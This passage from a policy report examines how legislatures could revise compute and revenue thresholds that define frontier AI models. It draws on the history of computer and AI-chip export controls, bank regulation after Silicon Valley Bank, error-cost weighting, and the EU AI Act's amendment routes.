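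Under the mixed design, a legislature has two numbers to revise, and evidence that one is wrong may not bear on the other. If a wealthy company built a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, lowering the revenue test would not bring it under the law. The new company in the example would gain no duties from a lower compute threshold.

### Total compute and AI-run research

Two proposals from 2026 cover how a company uses all its compute, including to run the AI systems that now help with its research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the government slow the most advanced AI development, a far stricter aim than that of any state law. Under one option, a company would have to spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that it mostly publishes, leaving at most 5% for making its models more capable.

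Another option would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers could use a model finished in January 2027 immediately, but the company could not use it to help build a successor until October. This rule doesn't become outdated as training gets more efficient, because the waiting period depends on when the model finished training, not how much compute it used. Auditors would have to judge which activities count as AI research, and a legislature would still have to decide which companies the rule covers.

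*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how a company could measure its use of compute. The company would log the chip-hours of every job, convert different chips to a common unit, and sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that don't. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. Dean and Larsen think the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but extra checks could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

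A law could use such records to decide which companies to cover. Total compute would be a crude test, because a company with a modest model but a popular chatbot needs many chips to answer its users. The compute used to make AI more capable would be a better test, and it would include experiments and AI-run research that the count for a single model leaves out. Outsiders can't currently apply either test. Epoch AI's analysis of where the world's AI compute goes acknowledges having no great estimate for each of the five developers with the most resources.

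Dean and Larsen suggest that, as a first step, companies publish these figures in the safety frameworks California already requires. The company with $200 million in revenue does not have to publish a framework, so it could devote nearly all its compute to AI-run research without disclosing it.

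## What happened when other technical thresholds were revised?

AI laws are too recent to show what happens after a government revises a compute threshold. American regulators have much longer experience with thresholds for computers, chips and banks. Computers are the closest precedent, because the United States used to require export licences for them based on how many operations they could perform.

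### Computer exports, 1992 to 2002

The US government wanted to keep powerful computers away from countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons. It rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a speed calculated from the machine's design. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2003), a report for Congress, lists the 1992 threshold for requiring an export licence as 195 MTOPS. By 2001, most new desktop computers ran at 2,000 to 6,000 MTOPS.

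So the government kept raising the threshold. From 1996 it varied by destination, and the later rows in the table show the threshold for civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India.

| Announced | Threshold (MTOPS) | Multiple of the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
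| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

Five of the seven increases came within thirty months, even though Congress had tried to slow them down. A 1997 law made the president justify each increase in a report and wait six months before part of it could take effect. The waiting period for the July 1999 increase ended on 1 February 2000, and the Clinton administration announced the next increase the same day.

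Officials set each threshold mainly by predicting which computers would soon be widely available. In August 2000 they expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to reach that point within months, so they set the threshold at 28,000. The law also required them to consider every potential military use of computers at the new level, and the effect on national security. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), an audit for the Senate, found that the president's report covered only 22 of 172 known military uses and did not assess the security effect of any of them. Forty-seven of the 172 uses ran on computers rated between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, which the increase had just freed from licensing.

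The forecasts of availability could also be wrong. Officials raised the threshold to 190,000 because computer companies that wanted a higher threshold had told them that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would become widely available in early 2002. Auditors for GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) contacted the ten companies that the president's report had named as makers of these servers. Only one, Unisys, was producing them in May 2002. Commerce Department officials said they had not done a formal study of foreign supply because the industry had made its case informally.

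Even an accurate forecast would not have shown that the computers were harmless. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat an often-told story that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter plane, on a computer rated at 958 MTOPS. Desktop computers were faster than that by 2001, but a 958-MTOPS machine could still do the same design work. The Defense Department later argued that many exported computers were becoming obsolete. GAO replied in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) that a computer the American government no longer finds useful may still have military uses for another country. AI regulators face the same choice between a threshold that follows the frontier and one tied to a fixed level of danger.

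### When a higher number stopped helping

The threshold applied to individual machines, but engineers could link many cheap computers into a cluster. By 1999, clusters built from ordinary parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold the government set the following year. A buyer in China or India could reach that level without importing anything that needed a licence.

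Officials disagreed about how much this mattered. The State Department thought clusters had made effective control impossible, while the Defense Department concluded in an October 2001 analysis that a cluster was less capable than a single high-performance machine. Staff at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build.

Criticism of MTOPS itself went back to a 1995 study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments. In 2000 and 2001, GAO, the think tank CSIS and the Defense Science Board recommended abandoning MTOPS but did not agree on a replacement. CSIS believed no technical measure would work. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that others argued an imperfect measure was better than none. In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the controls, but the 1997 law required him to keep them.

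The Commerce Department convened an expert panel in 2004. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, accepted a new formula in December 2005, and the American rule followed in April 2006, more than ten years after the 1995 study. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* estimates that the controls had been badly mismatched to their purpose for nearly seven of those years.

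### What the 2006 formula changed

The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only operations on long, precise numbers, which matter most in scientific simulation. Cheap processors had become very good at operations on short numbers, used for sound and video, and these had inflated their MTOPS ratings. The formula also gives a higher weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and which officials considered more useful for weapons work:

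Adjusted Peak Performance = 0.9 × vector speed + 0.3 × other speed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) sets the licence threshold at 0.75, with speed measured in trillions of operations per second. It explains that the weights roughly reflect how the two kinds of machine performed on real applications.

Suppose a vector computer runs at 0.85 trillion operations per second and an ordinary one at 2 trillion. Their scores are 0.765 and 0.6, so only the slower computer needs a licence. No change to a threshold based on raw speed could produce this result, because any number low enough to cover the vector computer would also cover the ordinary one. It requires a different metric, one that ranks the slower computer higher.

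The officials had considered other metrics, including a simpler count of processors and a more thorough measure that included the speed of memory and connections. They decided that the alternatives were either hard to define or needed more confidential data from manufacturers.

The new formula was easier to calculate and targeted the expensive, specially built machines that the government cared about most. But the change of metric also hid a large relaxation of the controls. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for export under extensive conditions. GAO found that 28 of them would no longer need a licence. Nobody could have seen this by comparing 190,000 MTOPS with 0.75 on the new scale, and the agencies could not document why they had chosen 0.75. (They disputed the finding that their process lacked rigour.)

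Officials also had to convert other thresholds in the regulations. For each one, they found a chip whose old rating matched the threshold, applied the new formula to it and rounded up. In the process, they discovered that every previous revision had overlooked a figure of 500 MTOPS in a section about the time allowed for reviewing licences. If an AI law repeats its compute threshold in several places, a revision could miss some of them in the same way.

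The limit still became outdated under the new metric. The Bureau of Industry and Security raised it after a report to Congress in February 2011. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) and a Federal Register (2016) notice each raised it further.

### How far the computer case applies to AI

An export control does little good once the buyer can get the same computer elsewhere, so wide availability was a fairly strong reason to raise the threshold. It is a weaker reason to exempt an AI developer from testing its model or reporting incidents, because those duties can still reduce the risk from that model when twenty other companies have similar models.

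Better hardware mostly made the computer threshold cover too many machines, whereas an AI threshold also misses models it should cover as algorithms become more efficient.

Computer clusters are the more useful parallel, because regulators measured single machines while buyers combined several. American state laws likewise count the compute used to train a single model, so they may not cover a model distilled from a larger one or a system that combines several small models.

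### AI chips, 2022 to 2023

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the chips used to train advanced AI models. The new chip category took effect on 21 October, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*. A chip needed a licence only if its processing score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The processing score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number.

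Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992, and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a licence. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. It later made the H800, a similar version of its newer H100.

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could escape it by giving up the less valuable feature, fast connections between chips. Slow connections hamper training one model across thousands of chips, but engineers can partly compensate by organising the work differently. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on H800s, Nvidia chips with these slower connections.

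The rule of 17 October 2023 dropped the limit on data exchange of 600 gigabytes per second, so the A800's processing score alone was enough to bring it under control. If the government had instead lowered the limit to 400, Nvidia might have designed a chip that ran at 399. The rule also introduced performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a score of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. For example, a chip with a score of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres would need a licence, because its density is 6.7. Without this test, a buyer could have combined many small chips, much as earlier buyers had combined small computers.

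*BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* describes an exception to the rule for chips that score below 4,800 and are neither designed nor marketed for data centres. This spared many gaming chips, but it made a chip's legal status depend partly on how its maker advertised it. Exporters of certain chips just below the limits had to notify the government. The rule took effect on 17 November, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that further updates were expected at least once a year.

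Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned companies that if they redesigned an AI chip around the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The 2023 revision had taken about a year, which was much slower than the response she threatened but far quicker than the change in the computer formula.

Nvidia then designed a third chip, the H20. The table uses the specifications reported for each chip.

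| Chip | Processing score | Data exchange (gigabytes per second) | Licence under the 2022 rule | Licence under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The H20 was less than half as fast as the A100 at calculation, but it could read its memory about twice as fast. Memory speed matters a great deal when a model is answering questions, and neither rule measured it. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or data-exchange speed. Three months later, the government agreed to let sales resume. The 2023 metric was better than the one it replaced, but its omission of memory speed mattered more once developers began using more inference compute.

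AI developers have less reason than Nvidia did to design around a threshold. Nvidia stood to lose a market worth billions of dollars, whereas a developer that stayed just below 10^26 FLOP would mainly avoid some publishing and reporting duties. The incentive would grow if those duties became more demanding.

Evasion would be harder to notice with AI models, however, because developers can keep their training compute secret. Nvidia had to tell customers what the A800 could do, so officials could learn it too. An AI law could borrow the notification band and require developers to report any model trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. A regulator would then see whether many models fell just below the threshold.

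### Banks, 2010 to 2023

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set stricter rules on capital and liquidity (money available to pay depositors) for bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. These companies also had to pass tests of whether they could survive a severe recession. Critics argued that the law treated medium-sized regional banks too much like the largest Wall Street banks.

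In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for stricter bank regulation to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets. The following year, the Federal Reserve used this discretion to keep some requirements for those banks and relax others.

Silicon Valley Bank's assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, to more than $200 billion. Many of its depositors were technology companies with balances far above the insured limit, and it had invested heavily in long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank failed the next day. Its assets were about four times the original threshold but had never reached the new one.

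In April 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. The review, led by vice chair for supervision Michael Barr, blamed the bank's managers for failing to control basic risks and the Federal Reserve's own supervisors for acting too slowly. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. The review also concluded that the looser rules and less assertive supervision had made matters worse. It estimated that under the earlier liquidity rule the bank would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. Barr acknowledged that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure.

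Michelle Bowman, another Federal Reserve governor, objected that a single board member had overseen the review. She also argued that the failure of a few banks with unusual business models did not justify new rules for a broad range of others. The 2022 stress tests support part of her case, because their severe scenario assumed falling interest rates and so would not have tested the bank against the rise in rates that hurt it. The estimated liquidity shortfall is better evidence that the change mattered, because it would have given supervisors a specific breach to act on months before the run.

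The effect of the new threshold is hard to separate from that of regulators' discretion. The Federal Reserve relaxed the liquidity rule for a $200 billion bank though Congress did not require it to, and supervisors already knew about many of the bank's problems. The power to bring additional companies under a rule, like the European Commission's power of designation, protects the public only if the authority is willing to use it.

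For almost five years after Congress raised the threshold, no bank in the discretionary band failed, so the savings on compliance were easier to see than the added risk. An AI threshold could look successful for the same reason, and probably for longer. Banks fail often enough for regulators to study the causes, but no AI model has yet caused the kind of catastrophe described in the American state laws.

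The comparison with banks is weaker for size itself. A bank's assets, which accountants audit, are a fair guide to how much damage its failure could do, but an AI developer's revenue is a much poorer guide to the danger of its models.

### When an AI law would need a new metric

A legislature can account for efficiency gains by changing the compute threshold, but no such threshold can cover a more capable model while excluding a less capable one that used more compute. If GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, any threshold that covered GPT-5 would also cover GPT-4.5. A legislature would have to use a metric other than compute to cover only GPT-5.

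The law could give different kinds of compute different weights, as the 2006 formula did for processors. Suppose it counted each operation used in reinforcement learning as five. A model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and 10^25 of reinforcement learning would score 9 × 10^25. A model with 8 × 10^25 of pretraining and no reinforcement learning would score lower, although it used more compute.

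The weight of five is invented, and finding a defensible one would be hard. In 2004 the Defense and Energy Departments could compare computers by running benchmark tests on them. To make a similar comparison for AI, researchers would need to know how much compute each leading model used at each stage of training, and developers rarely publish even the total.

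## What tests should a new definition pass?

A legislature that gave reinforcement learning five times the weight of pretraining would have to explain why the new count was better than the old one. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* provides part of the answer. It requires the Department of Technology to review the state's three frontier definitions every year and lists five factors it must consider. Other governments could use the same list, but it omits how dangerous a model is.

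### California's five factors

The department must consider similar thresholds in federal rules and international standards. If a federal law or regulation defines the category, the department must align with that definition as far as the purposes of the California law allow. No federal statute defines it yet, though the Center for Data Innovation notes that a bipartisan House draft would set the threshold at 10^26. A recent executive order set up a voluntary regime for frontier models without giving a compute figure. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, the order leaves that decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

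Using the same definition across jurisdictions spares developers from tracking several, but agreement between statutes is poor evidence that the threshold is right. New York and Illinois copied the threshold from California, which had copied it from the 2023 federal order, so all three statutes rely on the order's guess.

The department must also take input from academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies. When Bommasani and colleagues published a draft of their report for California, they received more than 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society, but a later consultation may be less balanced. In 2026, the California Department of Technology told contributors that it might publish responses under their names and that they should leave out confidential information. Publishing names makes lobbying easier to see, but reviewers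 most need developers' confidential training compute figures, and they will have to get those some other way.

The other three factors concern how easily people can apply the definition. Developers should be able to learn whether a model is covered before they train or deploy it. Bommasani and colleagues explain that a developer that finds out only after release cannot go back and follow rules about training data. The test should also be simple, and people outside the company should be able to verify the result.

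The section's opening words set a test of accuracy by requiring definitions to reflect technological developments and the scientific literature. The legislature also says there that "frontier model" should apply to "foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced frontier developers. This wording favours a threshold that rises with the leading models. But the department must also assess evidence relevant to the purposes of the law, which is mainly about catastrophic risk. Reviewers who faithfully followed the wording about the frontier could recommend a threshold that exempts dangerous models.

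Arnold and Bernardo proposed four further criteria in their comments on the draft report: how closely the proxy follows the risk, how hard it is to evade, how clearly a company can predict its status, and how well the definition adapts over time. Clarity overlaps with California's list, and the other three cover most of what that list leaves out.

### Rules that drift from their purpose

The Institute for Law & AI uses the term "governance misspecification" for a rule whose proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose. Its main illustration is the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's rule against vehicles in a park, which nobody can judge without knowing its purpose. The rule needlessly excludes electric cars if it is meant to protect visitors from diesel fumes, and it misses speakers that people carry in if it is meant to prevent loud music.

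A proxy can be worth keeping despite its errors. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is much easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, even though some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. A compute threshold that misclassifies some models should therefore be replaced only if the new definition works better when people apply it.

Before adopting a new definition, drafters should look for the easiest way around it. One American law failed in a way that its drafters might have caught with this test. In 1992 Congress required royalties on equipment for making digital copies of music, because it expected digital tape recorders to become common. Its definition of a digital musical recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court ruled that the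 law did not apply, because the Rio copied its music from a computer. The court acknowledged that any recorder could escape the law if its user passed the music through a computer first. AI developers could use distillation to get around a compute threshold in a similar way.

Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011, when its law defined driverless cars so broadly that the definition covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to replace the definition. Applying it to the cars then on sale would have exposed the problem. An AI regulator could likewise apply a proposed definition to a list of existing models and publish which ones would enter or leave the category. Secrecy about training compute would make the list incomplete, but the list would still show a large loosening of the definition, like the one GAO found in the 2006 computer rule.

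*The Governance Misspecification Problem* also recommends that legislators state a rule's purpose in its text, so that courts and regulators can interpret the proxy in light of that purpose. The paper concedes that there is little empirical evidence on whether such clauses work. They would at least make it harder for a reviewer to treat the number as an end in itself.

### Where the criteria conflict

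No available measure does well on every criterion.

| Measure | Known before training? | Simple? | Can outsiders verify it? | Does it follow danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, approximately | Fairly | Only with records of computer use | Loosely |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | No | No | Yes, with access to the model | Closely, if the tests are good |
| AI research spending | Usually | No | Only with audited accounts | Loosely |
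| Company revenue | Usually | Yes | Usually | Barely |
| Number of users | No | Fairly | Partly | Only for harms that grow with use |

The sharpest conflict is between early certainty, which favours compute, and accuracy, which favours tests of dangerous abilities. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* supports a two-stage law that uses compute first and capability tests second. Such a law reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, because the developer knows in advance that it will face tests, but not whether it will have the full set of duties afterwards.

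A simple definition is easier to evade, but each addition makes it harder for a new company to apply without a lawyer. A clause on distilled models would close one gap, but the regulator would have to decide how much copying counts as distillation. A weighted count of compute would need rules for sorting each operation into a category.

Bommasani and colleagues point out that outsiders can sometimes check a model's capability by rerunning an evaluation, whereas checking compute may require monitoring the developer's computers. People often assume that compute is the easier of the two to check. Testers should keep their questions secret, but this makes it harder for outsiders to rerun the evaluation. One solution is to let a second public body see the questions and repeat the test.

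California's wording helps somewhat to rank the criteria. The department should aim for earlier and simpler determinations "if possible", and even alignment with a federal definition matters less than the purposes of the law. So a reviewer should first discard definitions that don't identify the intended models, then choose the most practical of the rest. Definitions that rely on tests that cannot yet measure the danger would be discarded at the first step, even if those tests might track the danger closely in principle.

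### Weighing the two kinds of error

Suppose independent testers have examined every model on the market and found that ten are hazardous. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The existing compute threshold covers 30 models, including eight of the hazardous ones. A proposed higher threshold would cover only eight models, five of them hazardous.

| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
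| Models covered | 30 | 8 |
| Hazardous models covered | 8 | 5 |
| Harmless models wrongly covered | 22 | 3 |
| Hazardous models missed | 2 | 5 |
| Total errors | 24 | 8 |

The new threshold makes a third as many errors, and five of the eight models it covers are hazardous, compared with eight of 30 before. A developer's lobbyist could quote both figures truthfully. But the change would also exempt three hazardous models in return for freeing 19 harmless ones. If a miss costs *m* and a wrongful inclusion costs *w*, the new threshold is better only if

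3*m* < 19*w*, or *m* ÷ *w* < 6.3

So two legislatures that agree on every test result should still choose different thresholds if one considers a miss ten times as bad as a wrongful inclusion and the other considers it three times as bad. The first should keep the old threshold, and the second should adopt the new one.

The ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a wrongful inclusion depends partly on the duties. Suppose compliance costs a developer $2 million a year per covered model, and a hazardous model might cause a billion-dollar accident. If the duties cut the yearly chance of that accident by one percentage point, missing the model would lose $10 million of protection and save $2 million in compliance costs, for a net cost of $8 million. That is four times the cost of a wrongful inclusion, so the new threshold would be better. With a two-point reduction, the net cost would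 be $18 million, or nine times the cost of a wrongful inclusion, and the old threshold would be better. Nobody can currently measure the effect of a safety framework to within one percentage point. The calculation also leaves out deaths.

Better evidence can still change the break-even ratio. If further tests showed that two of the 22 supposedly harmless models were hazardous, and the new threshold would exempt both, the change would exempt five hazardous models and 17 harmless ones. The break-even ratio would fall from 6.3 to 3.4.

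Evidence alone can settle the choice only when one definition is at least as good as the other on both kinds of error. For example, suppose a new definition covered 20 models, including eight hazardous ones. It would wrongly cover 12 models and miss two, so it would beat the old threshold however the two errors were weighted. Moving a single threshold can't reduce both errors at once, because raising it only removes models and lowering it only adds them. Reducing both requires a second test or a different metric, which is a strong reason to look for one before arguing about where to set the threshold.

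### What counts as good evidence

Whoever produces the evidence usually has an interest in the result. A developer just above the threshold benefits from raising it, while a larger rival may benefit from lowering it so that its competitors have the same duties. Companies hold most of the data, so reviewers can't ignore their evidence. But reviewers can ask for the underlying records and give more weight to findings that go against the company's interest, such as a developer's report that its own exempt model is dangerous.

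The evidence also has to be about the danger the law addresses. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that DeepSeek's latest models would not meet California's compute test, although the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak (make them ignore their safeguards) than similar American models. This weakness doesn't prove that the threshold missed a catastrophic risk. Weak safeguards matter more when a model can do more harm without them, so the reviewer would still need tests of the models' dangerous abilities.

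Another team using its own test set-up should be able to get a similar result. Several publications citing the same estimate do not count as replication. The Center for Data Innovation and Mondaq both report projections of how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP, but their figures match Epoch AI's median forecast, so a reviewer who counted them as separate findings would be much too confident.

A confirmed danger in one small model justifies acting on that model and searching for others like it, but changing the numerical threshold for everyone requires a trend across several developers.

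A lack of known failures is weak evidence that a definition works if nobody has looked for them. Testers rarely examine models below the threshold because no law requires it. If they tested 20 such models chosen at random from a large pool and found none hazardous, up to 14% of the pool could still be hazardous at the usual 95% confidence level. A regulator that wants to know what its definition misses should pay for this kind of random testing every year.

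Waiting for a catastrophe before accepting that a model is dangerous would be a mistake. Bommasani and colleagues count modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, partly because the science of testing AI is still immature. *Trust but Verify* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting early may entrench a bad policy and acting late may leave the public exposed. One response is to require stronger evidence for heavier proposed duties. A plausible forecast might justify requiring a developer to report its compute, but test results should be needed to justify requiring a yearly audit.

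The error-cost ratio also gives a way to set the burden of proof. If a miss costs *k* times as much as a wrongful inclusion, the law should cover a model whenever the probability that it is hazardous exceeds

1 ÷ (1 + *k*)

When a miss and an unnecessary set of reports are equally bad, the required probability is 50%, or "more likely than not". It falls to about 14% if a miss is 6.3 times as bad, and to just under 5% if it is 20 times as bad. A legislature that demands proof that a model is probably dangerous has therefore implicitly decided that a miss is no worse than an unnecessary set of reports.

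Arnold and Bernardo suggest a higher burden of proof for extending a law to open-source models, which bring wide benefits and often come from developers with little money. The regulator might have to show that these models materially increase a specific risk, that lighter measures would not be enough, and that the new restriction is narrow. This burden is sensible for costly duties but harder to defend for a simple notification, because nobody can withdraw a model's parameters once they are published.

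For most other models, the burden of proof should depend on who has the information. A regulator that wants to lower a threshold should have to show a trend, which it can do with public tests and estimates. A developer that wants to raise one should have to supply confirmed compute figures and test results for the models that would leave the category, since outsiders can't produce them. If the developer refuses, the threshold should stay unchanged.

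### When to reopen the definition

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes the common view that rapid technological change demands equally rapid lawmaking, and cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's warning about laws made out of fear. This is a good argument for patience in imposing new duties. It is less persuasive about a threshold already in force, because the law's effect changes as training methods improve, even if the number stays the same.

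Gasser (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, criticises replacing each failed metric as if the failure were an isolated technical fault. A measure degrades when companies organise their work around it, and its replacement will degrade for the same reason. When a government adopts a new definition, it should therefore also decide how it will notice when that definition fails.

Legislators can schedule reviews, tie them to events, link the threshold to an index, or give the definition an expiry date.

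A scheduled review, such as California's yearly one, lets everyone prepare. But *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that while periodic reviews often work well in other countries, American agencies often treat them as a formality. That is harder to do if the agency must answer the same questions every year, such as which models the definition covered, which dangerous ones it missed, and what happened in the random sample.

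Yearly reviews could also produce yearly changes, which would make planning difficult. A tolerance band would prevent this. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores are typically off by a factor of two, so the law could keep the threshold where it is until the evidence pointed to at least a threefold change. If efficiency improved by a factor of 1.8 each year, a threshold meant to track a fixed level of danger would then move about every two years. Each change could apply only to training runs that began at least six months later.

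Reviews triggered by specified events respond better to surprises. A law might require a review within 90 days if two independent teams confirmed a listed dangerous ability in a model below the threshold, or if the number of covered developers passed 20. The event should start the review without automatically changing the threshold, because one alarming case can be misleading. Interested parties can still influence whether a review happens. A company might avoid running a test that could trigger one, or an agency might decline to recognise the results. Letting an independent scientific panel start a review would make both tactics less effective.

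Indexing adjusts the threshold by formula, so nobody can lobby over each adjustment. It works well for sums of money because governments already publish inflation figures, but nobody publishes an official index of algorithmic efficiency, and a mistake in the assumed rate compounds. Suppose a law starting at 10^26 FLOP divides its threshold by three each year, but efficiency really improves only 1.8 times a year. After four years the threshold would be about 1.2 × 10^24 instead of 9.5 × 10^24, nearly eight times too low. Companies would also concentrate their lobbying on the formula, because small changes to the rate have large effects later. A legislature that uses an index should have a public body calculate it from published data and limit how far the threshold can move before a full review.

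An expiry date forces a decision on a new definition, but its effect depends on what happens if nobody makes one. The final version of California's vetoed SB 1047 scheduled a new definition for 1 January 2027. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the old definition would have continued if the responsible agency had not adopted a regulation by then. This avoided a gap in the law but removed most of the pressure to act. Without a fallback, developers that wanted no regulation could avoid it by delaying the decision. The default should guard against whichever error the legislature considers worse. For light reporting duties, that will usually mean keeping the old definition.

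A single model's frontier status can also expire. American chemical law treats a chemical as new only until it appears on the Environmental Protection Agency's list of known substances. *Legal Considerations* discusses a similar definition for AI, under which models would leave the frontier category once regulators understood their abilities and risks. This would keep the category small without raising the threshold, and give developers a reason to help regulators understand their models. But understanding a model should not be enough to remove it from the category, since regulators may understand that it is dangerous. Regulators would also need the power to return a model to the category if its abilities grew after release.

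Whichever method a legislature chooses, it can limit the scope of later updates. Arnold and Bernardo propose a clause that would let an updated definition cover only the most advanced models in at least one domain, or models that materially increase a named harm. That would prevent an agency from extending a law about catastrophes to ordinary chatbots. The law should also stop an agency under industry pressure from narrowing the definition until it covers no models. For example, it could forbid any threshold increase that would exempt a model in which independent testers had confirmed a listed danger.

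Open bargaining over a definition is legitimate, but its outcome is not a finding about risk. While SB 53 was still a bill, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) recorded that legislators had narrowed it to address opponents' concerns, partly by raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. That may have been a reasonable concession to pass the law. A reviewer who is now asked to defend the $500 million figure should look for evidence about what developers of that size can afford, rather than assume that the legislature had any.

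## How can the European Union change its threshold?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the Council (the member states' governments) objects. It can also make decisions about individual models without changing the threshold, by including a capable model that falls below it or exempting a weak one that exceeds it.

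| Route | What it can change | Who decides | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | The number, and the benchmarks used beside it | Commission, subject to a veto by Parliament or Council | Normally three to six months after adoption |
| Designation | The status of one model below the threshold | Commission | When the Commission informs the developer |
| Rebuttal | The status of one model above the threshold | Commission, on the developer's arguments | When the Commission informs the developer that it agrees |
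| Guidelines | How the Commission reads the Act | Commission, though the EU's Court of Justice can disagree | On publication, without binding force |
| Amending the Act | Anything, including what "high-impact capabilities" means | Parliament and Council | When the amending law applies |

### A delegated act

Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the European Commission amend the threshold by delegated act, a binding measure that changes details of an EU law. According to the text on its *Article 51* page, the Commission "shall" do this "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The law firm Pinsent Masons reads the clause as a statutory duty. That duty would be hard to enforce because the Commission judges what is necessary and Article 51, unlike California's law, sets no date for a review.

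The European Commission's *Article 97* page describes the procedure. The Commission first consults experts chosen by each member state. After adopting the act, it notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time, and they have three months to object. Either can extend that period by three months, and the act can enter into force early if both say they won't object. If the Commission adopted and notified a new threshold on 1 February 2027, it could normally enter into force at the start of May, or at the start of August if Parliament or the Council asked for more time.

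Parliament and the Council can block the act but cannot rewrite it. If Parliament opposed a rise to 10^26 but would have accepted 5 × 10^25, it could only object and hope for a second attempt. The threshold would meanwhile stay at 10^25, so the procedure favours the existing number. An objection is not easy to get, though, because Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council.

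Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts at any time, although acts already in force would remain so. The current grant runs for five years from 1 August 2024, then renews automatically unless either institution opposes the renewal by about the beginning of May 2029.

The Commission cannot use this power to change the purpose of the category. Article 97 lists every provision that allows delegated acts, and the list does not include Article 3, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also state that the definition does not refer to a fixed level of capability. To lower the threshold to 4 × 10^24, the Commission would therefore have to show that models trained with that much compute match the capabilities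 of the most advanced models, not just that they had become dangerous.

According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, a delegated act could adjust the threshold's value, introduce additional thresholds, or do both. It is less clear whether the Commission could drop compute altogether, since Article 51(3) mentions only amending thresholds and supplementing benchmarks and indicators. A developer harmed by an act that went beyond those changes could ask the Court of Justice to annul it.

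### Designation below the threshold

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and it matches the best models on the market. The Act does not presume that the model has high-impact capabilities, but the Commission can still designate it as a model with systemic risk if, based on the criteria in Annex XIII, its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the leading models.

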